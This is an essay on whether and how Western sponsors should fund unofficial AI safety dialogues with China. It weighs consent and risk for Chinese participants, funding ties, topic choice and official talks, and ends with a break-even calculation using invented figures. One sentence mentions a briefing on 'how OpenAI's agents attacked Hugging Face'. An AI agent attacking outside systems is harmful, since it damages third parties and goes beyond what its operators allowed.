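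Some philosophers would allow far more than persuasion in extreme cases. Fabre (2018) argues in *The Case for Foreign Electoral Subversion* that voters lose their democratic rights when they use them to authorise mass violations of human rights. Outsiders may then be justified in funding the other candidate or even tampering with the vote, if the response is proportionate and does not do more damage in the long run. Someone might extend this argument to a country whose AI developers were recklessly endangering everyone. But experts disagree about how large the danger is, and if the argument justified any subversion over AI today, it would first justify Chinese subversion in the United States, because American companies have the most powerful models.

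### Would a democracy accept the same from its rival?

People easily excuse their own side's conduct, so it helps to ask whether a democracy would accept the same conduct from a rival. Rafanelli suggests that powerful states could open themselves to the same kinds of influence they exert on others. Acceptance is better judged by what democracies allow by law and tolerate in practice than by whether anyone objects, because some politician in Washington will object to almost any Chinese activity.

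A published joint statement is easy to defend. Suppose a Chinese foundation paid for a meeting in Shanghai where American and Chinese scientists called on both governments to make safety tests compulsory. Americans could see who had signed and reject the proposal if they disliked it. Democracies already accept much the same thing, as when Chinese scholars spoke about existential risk in Washington in April 2026. The statement would be even easier to defend if it named its funders and placed equal demands on both countries.

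A foreign-funded research post is harder to judge. If the same foundation paid for a post in AI policy at an American university, and its holder sometimes advised Congress, this would be legal, though universities must report large foreign gifts to the government. Many Americans would still be uneasy. In 2019 the United States had about 100 Confucius Institutes, which are Chinese-funded centres for language and culture. Almost all of them had closed by 2023, after pressure from Congress.

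Whether a Chinese foundation can legitimately pay for a post at an American university depends mostly on the terms. If the foundation could pick a sympathetic scholar and end the grant when the scholar changed their mind, Americans would reasonably call it bought advice. It would be hard to object if the university chose the scholar, and the scholar was free to publish conclusions the foundation disliked and told officials who was paying. An American foundation that pays for a post at a Chinese university should accept those same terms.

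Undisclosed support for a faction fails the test. In 1976 and 1978, according to Damrosch, South Africa's apartheid government secretly spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to help defeat two American senators who had opposed its interests. If Beijing secretly paid a Washington think tank to campaign against chip controls, even many opponents of the controls would be angry. Foreigners may not donate to American election campaigns at all. A democracy would therefore have no good defense if China caught it secretly paying one group of Chinese advisers to defeat another. Democracies have done such things, as America did in Italy, but that doesn't show they would accept the same from other states.

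Secrecy has serious defenders. Pattison (2018), in *Covert Positive Incentives as an Alternative to War*, argues that governments trying to change another state's behaviour should prefer hidden rewards to open ones, partly because public opinion can't block hidden ones. Cibralic thinks it is arguably justified for American officials to hide who they are when they give Latin American newspapers true information that the papers would otherwise distrust. Both arguments are weaker for AI dialogues because the Chinese recipient would bear most of the risk. If the authorities found out, they could truthfully accuse the recipient of having secret foreign backing.

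Conduct that passes the test can still be reckless. An American professor with Chinese funding may face hostile questions from Congress, while a Chinese professor with American funding could go to prison.

### What organisers owe local partners

Organisers should get each participant's informed consent. This means telling them who is paying, including where any intermediary got its money, what the sponsor hopes will change, and what else it supports. Participants also need to know whether anyone will brief a government or intelligence agency afterwards. A Chinese scientist might agree to attend a workshop on AI testing but withdraw on learning that its funder also lobbies for chip controls.

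An invitation from the local side helps make outside influence legitimate. In *Promoting justice*, Pasquali discusses Tostan, an organisation that starts human-rights classes only after a community has invited it in, and that revised its courses after participants commented on them. Pasquali thinks such a programme hardly needs a justification. Consent is less clear in China, where a ministry or an institute's director may accept an invitation on a researcher's behalf. The organiser should also ask the researcher privately and make it easy to say no.

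Money can also distort consent. A doctoral student offered a well-paid fellowship abroad may play down the danger, so sponsors should keep payments close to normal academic rates. Participants can't consent for their students or relatives, whom the police may also question. Organisers can't foresee every danger. George Soros could not foresee that a rival faction would turn his China fund against its patrons. Organisers should tell participants about this uncertainty and ask for their consent again when relations worsen.

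Participants should approve any use of their name, photograph or words, in both languages, before publication. This conflicts with the organiser's need to show donors that a dialogue worked. If an organiser reports that a particular scientist carried its ideas to the Chinese leadership, the claim could help raise money, but a prosecutor could also quote it against the scientist. Organisers should leave such claims out of anything they publish, even if they lose a grant as a result.

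Control over publicity does not include hiding the sponsor from the authorities. If a participant asks for help hiding foreign money from an employer or the police, the organiser should refuse, because helping would turn the project into secret support.

Participants also need to be able to withdraw without giving a reason or repaying their costs. People may notice when a name disappears from a list, so organisers can wait until after the meeting to publish names, and include only those who still agree. Organisers can't recall a statement once newspapers have printed it, and they should say so before anyone signs. The sponsor also has a duty not to stop funding a Chinese researcher suddenly, because that may leave the researcher with no salary and a foreign connection to explain.

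### Governments, foundations and companies

The non-intervention principle binds states, so it applies most directly when a government organises the contact. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations sets a stricter rule for diplomats, who must not interfere in the internal affairs of the country that receives them. An American embassy that quietly coached one side of a Chinese policy dispute would be much harder to defend than a university that did so. The advantage of government-led contact is that a government can speak for itself and must answer to its voters for what it does.

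Rafanelli gives private organisations more freedom than states, partly because only states can deny another state its standing as an equal. But a foundation may answer only to a rich donor, and it gains no extra freedom if a government directs its work. Donors who fund AI safety can also invest in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Participants should know about such ties, even when the donor's concern about safety is sincere.

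Companies may profit directly if a competitor slows down. Pasquali imagines two equally effective programmes that promote justice, one run by a group committed to the cause and the other by friends who just want to earn a living together. If results are all that matters, a donor has no reason to prefer either one. By the same reasoning, a safety test from OpenAI is worth having if it works, whatever OpenAI hopes to gain.

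A company's motives matter more when others can't easily check its advice. Chinese engineers can run a safety test themselves, but they can't verify an American executive's claim that everyone needs to slow down. Knowing that the executive's company is ahead would help them decide how far to trust the claim. Companies should therefore be able to join dialogues and share their methods, but someone who doesn't sell AI should choose the participants and write the agenda.

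## Which forms of engagement are worth their cost?

A lawful dialogue that treats its participants fairly can still waste money. Its organiser has to decide who pays, who comes, what they discuss and what they publish. The sponsor also has to ask whether official talks or publishing good safety research would achieve more.

### Who pays, who comes and what they publish

Guest and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote a guide for organisers of AI dialogues in 2023. It is dated the day of the first IDAIS meeting, so they had few such dialogues to learn from. They relied on two earlier series of meetings, a single conference, handbooks about unofficial diplomacy that mostly concern violent conflict, and their own experience, though they admit they had done little work on such dialogues. Their advice is sensible, but closer to informed common sense than to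 tested findings.

They recommend funding from foundations with no strong party ties and no reputation for being hostile or friendly to the countries taking part. The Pugwash conferences made the mistake of taking much of their money from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans thought biased towards communism. Lyndon Johnson's administration kept its distance because it feared political attacks, yet in those same years Pugwash scientists were making headway with Soviet colleagues on missile defence. Eaton's funding seems to have reduced the conferences' influence more in Washington than in Moscow.

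Private funding also helps a dialogue survive bad relations between governments. After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended official climate and military talks, Kimmel recalls. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that AI governance research is less fragile than climate cooperation because foundations can pay for it and universities can host it. Experience in nuclear security partly supports this. Rivalry has derailed official work there, but experts from both countries still met near Beijing in July 2026, according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that co-hosted the meeting. The other hosts were a Chinese state centre and an association tied to the foreign ministry, so the meeting still depended on the Chinese government's goodwill.

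A government that pays for a dialogue, as the Pentagon did for the nuclear talks of 2004–2019, at least has a reason to read the results. China Focus observes that researchers in US-China dialogues have little contact with the people who brief Congress on AI. Private funding is probably the better default, provided the organiser budgets for briefing officials afterwards and tells participants about the briefings in advance.

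Guest and colleagues generally favour including other countries, which makes a meeting look less like a contest between the two strongest powers. But neutral experts are hard to find. Of the ten countries that publish the most AI research, Guest and colleagues count only India as neither one of the rivals nor a clear American ally, so a Chinese participant may feel outnumbered by Britons and Canadians. Meeting in Singapore or Switzerland helps a little. Cold War experience suggests that small groups from two countries are better for changing minds, since the main Pugwash conferences left too little time for long arguments. An organiser could hold a broad meeting for legitimacy and keep a small group going afterwards.

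Technical subjects tend to produce better conversations because they have clearer right answers. In 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss safety rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Guest and colleagues write that Paul Berg, the main organiser, thought people were most interested in the technical questions, such as how to modify organisms so that they couldn't live outside a laboratory.

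But technical discussions can give a rival knowledge that makes its AI more capable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research organisation, suggests that it may be safer to discuss risk-management rules and incident reporting. Americans could learn from China about incident reporting, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

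Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, are less restrictive. They think experts can share certain technical methods at little risk, such as ways to detect abnormal behavior in an AI system or keep it from seeking power. They also warn that a participant who mentions which research a company is investing in may reveal how advanced its models are, a leak that a ban on technical detail could miss. Choosing topics one by one seems better than avoiding technical subjects altogether, since scientists have little reason to attend a meeting with no technical content.

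Organisers can combine private talks with a public statement. Guest and colleagues suggest that participants should be free to use what they hear but not to say who said it. The organiser can then publish a summary and name only those participants for whom publicity does more good than harm. At Asilomar, the organisers invited journalists because Berg didn't want people to think a secretive group had imposed rules. The US National Institutes of Health adopted the meeting's recommendations. But few of the scientists at Asilomar had reason to fear their own governments.

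A published text also lets outsiders check what a dialogue achieved. Researchers can compare the IDAIS statements with China's later safety frameworks, but they can't make a similar comparison for a closed meeting that leaves no record.

Senior figures can take an idea to a minister straight away. Young researchers can also become influential, as Sun Xiangli did in Chinese arms control, but that may take decades, and governments may have to make their main decisions about AI sooner. Junior people are also less protected if their foreign ties become a liability. A sponsor with a small budget should probably spend most of it on senior people and the staff who draft their advice, and should invite many of them back. The nuclear dialogue spent its first four or five years mostly on vocabulary, and new participants would have had to start again.

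### What thirteen experts thought talks could achieve

A dialogue is more useful if governments might act on its subject. Kimmel's September 2026 survey offers some evidence about which subjects meet that test in official US-China talks on AI safety. He surveyed seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China under Barack Obama, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, and six people who worked in unofficial dialogues. Each person scored twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility (the chance that official talks would make real progress) and value (the topic's importance in reducing serious risks). Some of the topics came from *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025).

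Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, though the dialogue participants considered the topics more urgent than the officials did. They differed mainly on whether it was feasible. The officials were hopeful only about cooperation on nuclear risk and on repairing open-source software.

When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, four topics led:

- the use of current or near-future models to make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
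- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- renewed talks on nuclear risk.

Of these four, the officials gave only nuclear risk a better than even chance. The other three must owe their position to their perceived value or to the dialogue participants' optimism. But further talks on nuclear risk may add less, since the two countries already agreed in 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

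With groups this small, one person can change the ranking. If one of the seven officials had scored a topic 5 instead of 1, its average would have risen by more than half a point. Kimmel also found the participants through his professional contacts and some referrals, so neither group is a fair sample of its profession.

The difference in optimism is more credible because it appears across almost the whole list. The officials may have learned from experience how such talks fail. But people who expect failure are also less likely to join an unofficial dialogue, and much of the officials' experience came before models could find serious security flaws by themselves. The survey is decent evidence that a sponsor should not rely only on dialogue participants to predict success, but weak evidence for choosing one topic over another.

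### Official talks and their sceptics

Only official talks can commit a government, and supporters of such talks disagree about whether to seek commitments yet. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would put some limits on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that this asks too much. It proposes that technical experts from both governments meet regularly and share ways of testing models, with neither side making concessions. Its precedent is the 2024 statement that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Both countries already wanted this, so they only had to negotiate when and how to say it. Statements like this are easier to get because they record what both countries already want, but they change little for the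 same reason.

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, was more ambitious in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Shortly before the September summit, it proposed five results, including an emergency line, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" and a working group on slowing the most advanced AI. ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents and on faster work on military crisis communications. There is no public sign that they agreed to slow AI development. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) had predicted that week in *AI Safety* that there would be little agreement on AI, and they were mostly right.

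Some Americans would keep talks very narrow or avoid them. Guest and Williams note that some US policymakers complain that Washington has to make concessions just to get a meeting. The Carnegie Endowment reports that at Geneva in 2024 the Chinese side wanted export controls lifted, so Americans have some reason to expect China to ask for chips in return for safety promises. Kimmel describes a more hawkish group who think China itself is the main AI safety risk. They complain that Chinese companies copy American models and release powerful ones for anyone to download, and that Beijing has been slow to keep earlier promises on hacking and trade.

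Kimmel thinks these are fair points but doesn't accept that they make cooperation on safety hopeless. He would leave export controls to economic talks. He thinks the two sides will never agree on censorship, so he wants Washington to prepare its own countermeasures. That still leaves room to cooperate on dangers to both countries, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons. The sceptics' case against trading chips for safety is strong, but it hardly applies to unofficial dialogues, because the participants have no chips to offer.

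Governments have found it difficult to keep AI safety separate from export controls. McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander want AI safety talks to exclude export controls, but Global Times reported that the September dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations. The Asia Society says that neither government has institutions that combine the ability to test models with authority over national security and skill in diplomacy.

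Outside experts could fill some of that gap. Kimmel suggests that Washington publicly ask for their views before the talks, as it did when it planned a US-China Board of Trade. This would cost very little and would give people from unofficial dialogues an open way to tell officials what they had learned.

### Sharing methods without seeking influence

A country can make its rival safer without changing anyone's mind. The United States tried this in the early 1960s, when it shared the basic design of its electronic warhead locks with the Soviet Union. American officials didn't need to build a friendly faction in Moscow first, because Soviet leaders already wanted to control their own weapons. It is uncertain how much sharing the design sped up the Soviet Union's adoption of locks.

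The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who examined this case in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), argues that a government can describe a simple device in a speech or a document, but engineers need long contact to pass on a complex one. According to RAND, earlier engagement between experts helped the United States share the locks with the Soviet Union, and a lack of it hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, even though other conditions favoured it. Dialogue may therefore be useful even to a sponsor who only wants to hand over a safety method.

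Safety technology can also encourage risk-taking. American officials worried that better locks on its nuclear weapons would lead Pakistan to keep them closer to launch. RAND sees a similar danger in AI, because China might put a slightly safer but still unreliable system into military use and cause a crisis.

The simplest way to share AI safety research is to publish it. The Center for American Progress wants the United States and China to publish their latest research on alignment (making AI pursue the aims its developers intend) and on keeping models under control. It thinks the United States might gain from publishing some of this work even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could build the methods into models that people everywhere download.

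Publishing safety research can still help a competitor. RAND notes that research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which are especially useful to Chinese developers who are short of chips. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests that if a technique made models 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, but a sponsor can roughly compare the two effects instead of rejecting anything that helps a rival.

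Published methods also put Chinese researchers at less risk. An engineer in Shanghai can download a paper without meeting a foreigner or explaining a grant. This makes publishing better than a dialogue when Chinese developers want to run a test but don't know how. Publishing does much less when they know how to run the test but don't want to.

### Safety in parallel and by example

Sheehan calls his proposal "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the dangers of its AI for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and the most important decisions would be domestic. Contact would help each side test its models better and know what the other was doing about safety, and binding agreements would be welcome but not necessary.

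Sheehan doesn't expect the two sides to trust each other's intentions. Americans can't rely on a Chinese official's statement that Beijing takes a risk "very seriously", but after several hours of questions they can often tell whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. That is useful evidence of what China might do, though not a guarantee. Sheehan would end the talks if China only wanted to trade safety promises for chips.

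To build a constituency that could shift the debate in Beijing, an organiser would look for influential people who already worry about catastrophe. Under Sheehan's approach, the organiser would instead invite the people who test models and write standards, whether or not they worry about superintelligence. Americans would also be there to learn, since China has years of practice in registering and testing models. This could make the meetings look less like an attempt to hold China back.

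Knowing more about a rival doesn't always make a race safer. Guest and Williams describe two mathematical models of competition in AI. In the older one, developers take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, but in the newer one this happens only when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Participants in meetings should therefore talk mostly about how each side tests its AI models and little about how powerful those models are. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough. If Chinese testers became very good at finding dangers but could not delay a release, somebody would still have to persuade the officials who could.

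A democracy can also try to influence China by improving safety at home. Helen Toner, who directs a security and technology centre at Georgetown University, would "honestly show what we're observing and what we're doing about it". The Center for American Progress wanted the United States to begin the September talks with a technical briefing on how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and take questions from the Chinese side.

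Chinese state television had made a similar demand in a post before the talks, saying that the United States should prove its rules bind American companies before asking China to restrict models. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States had already largely met this demand. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require outside audits of advanced models from 2028. But the federal government had kept its own framework for releasing models secret, so Chinese regulators couldn't copy it.

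Setting an example in the United States puts nobody in China at risk, and safer American models are worth having even if Beijing doesn't follow. But setting that example does impose costs on American companies. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September that the United States can't pause because China won't. This is a reasonable objection to a pause but not to publishing test results.

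The United States could instead rely on its technical lead. RAND argues that even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. Americans could use the time to find and fix weaknesses before Chinese models, or criminals using those models, can exploit them. The lead is useful for safety only if they do this, and it doesn't make the Chinese models safer. The United States could also talk with China while keeping its lead. McGuire wants much tighter export controls and still sees room for cooperation on safety, although each new restriction makes that cooperation harder to defend in Beijing.

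### A break-even calculation with invented figures

Engagement is worthwhile for a sponsor if pB > qH + C, where B is the benefit of a policy change, p is the chance that the programme causes it, H is the harm if the programme taints participants or leaks knowledge, q is the chance of that harm, and C is the cost of the programme. The programme breaks even when p equals (qH + C) / B.

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a foundation is considering a five-year dialogue that costs $2 million. It hopes the dialogue will lead China to require developers to test models for biological misuse, a change it values at $1,000 million. It estimates a 5 per cent chance of taint or leakage that would cause $40 million of harm, so the expected harm is $2 million. The dialogue is worth funding if p, its chance of causing the change, is at least (2 + 2) / 1,000, or 0.4 per cent (1 in 250).

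The talks might also yield useful information, worth I. The lowest p then becomes (qH + C − I) / B.

| Invented case | Chance of harm (q) | Value of information (I) | Lowest p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 5% | 0 | 0.4% |
| Relations worsen | 25% | 0 | 1.2% |
| Talks yield information | 5% | $3 million | 0.1% |
| Both | 25% | $3 million | 0.9% |

With the starting figures, information worth more than $4 million would justify the programme even if the programme never affected Chinese policy. The former American officials in Chow's report think Washington learns about China's progress and weaknesses from safety talks. But they were discussing official talks, and what a private group learns is useful to a government only if someone passes it on.

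The thresholds are low because the assumed benefit is so large, and a sponsor could justify almost anything this way. The record of AI dialogues doesn't help much in estimating p. Concordia AI has counted twelve unofficial series between China and the West, and nobody has shown that any of them led to a binding safety rule. But even if each had an independent 20 per cent chance of doing so, there would be about a 7 per cent chance that none did. The record makes a success rate of 50 per cent very hard to believe, but it is too short to tell 0.4 per cent from 5 per cent.

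The formula also leaves out the risk of backfire. Guest and colleagues say that they and people they know have repeatedly seen warnings about powerful AI make others want their own side to build it faster. Suppose the dialogue has a 1 per cent chance of moving Chinese policy in the wrong direction, at a loss of $1,000 million. The lowest p then rises from 0.4 to 1.4 per cent. An organiser with these figures should worry more about alarming people into building faster than about the cost of holding the dialogue.

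Putting a price on harm can hide who suffers it. A Chinese participant could lose a career, while the foundation would lose at most $2 million. A sponsor should therefore refuse to expose participants to some risks, even when the estimated benefits outweigh the total harm.

A programme that breaks even may still be worse than the alternatives. Suppose the dialogue has a 1 per cent chance of success, with the starting figures and no backfire. Its expected gain is $6 million, which is $10 million minus $4 million in spending and expected harm. Spending the same $2 million on publishing test methods might have only a 0.7 per cent chance of success but almost no risk of harm, for an expected gain of $5 million. The dialogue is therefore slightly better while relations are calm. If relations worsen and the chance of harm rises to 25 per cent, the dialogue has an expected loss of $2 million, while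 publishing still has an expected gain of $5 million.
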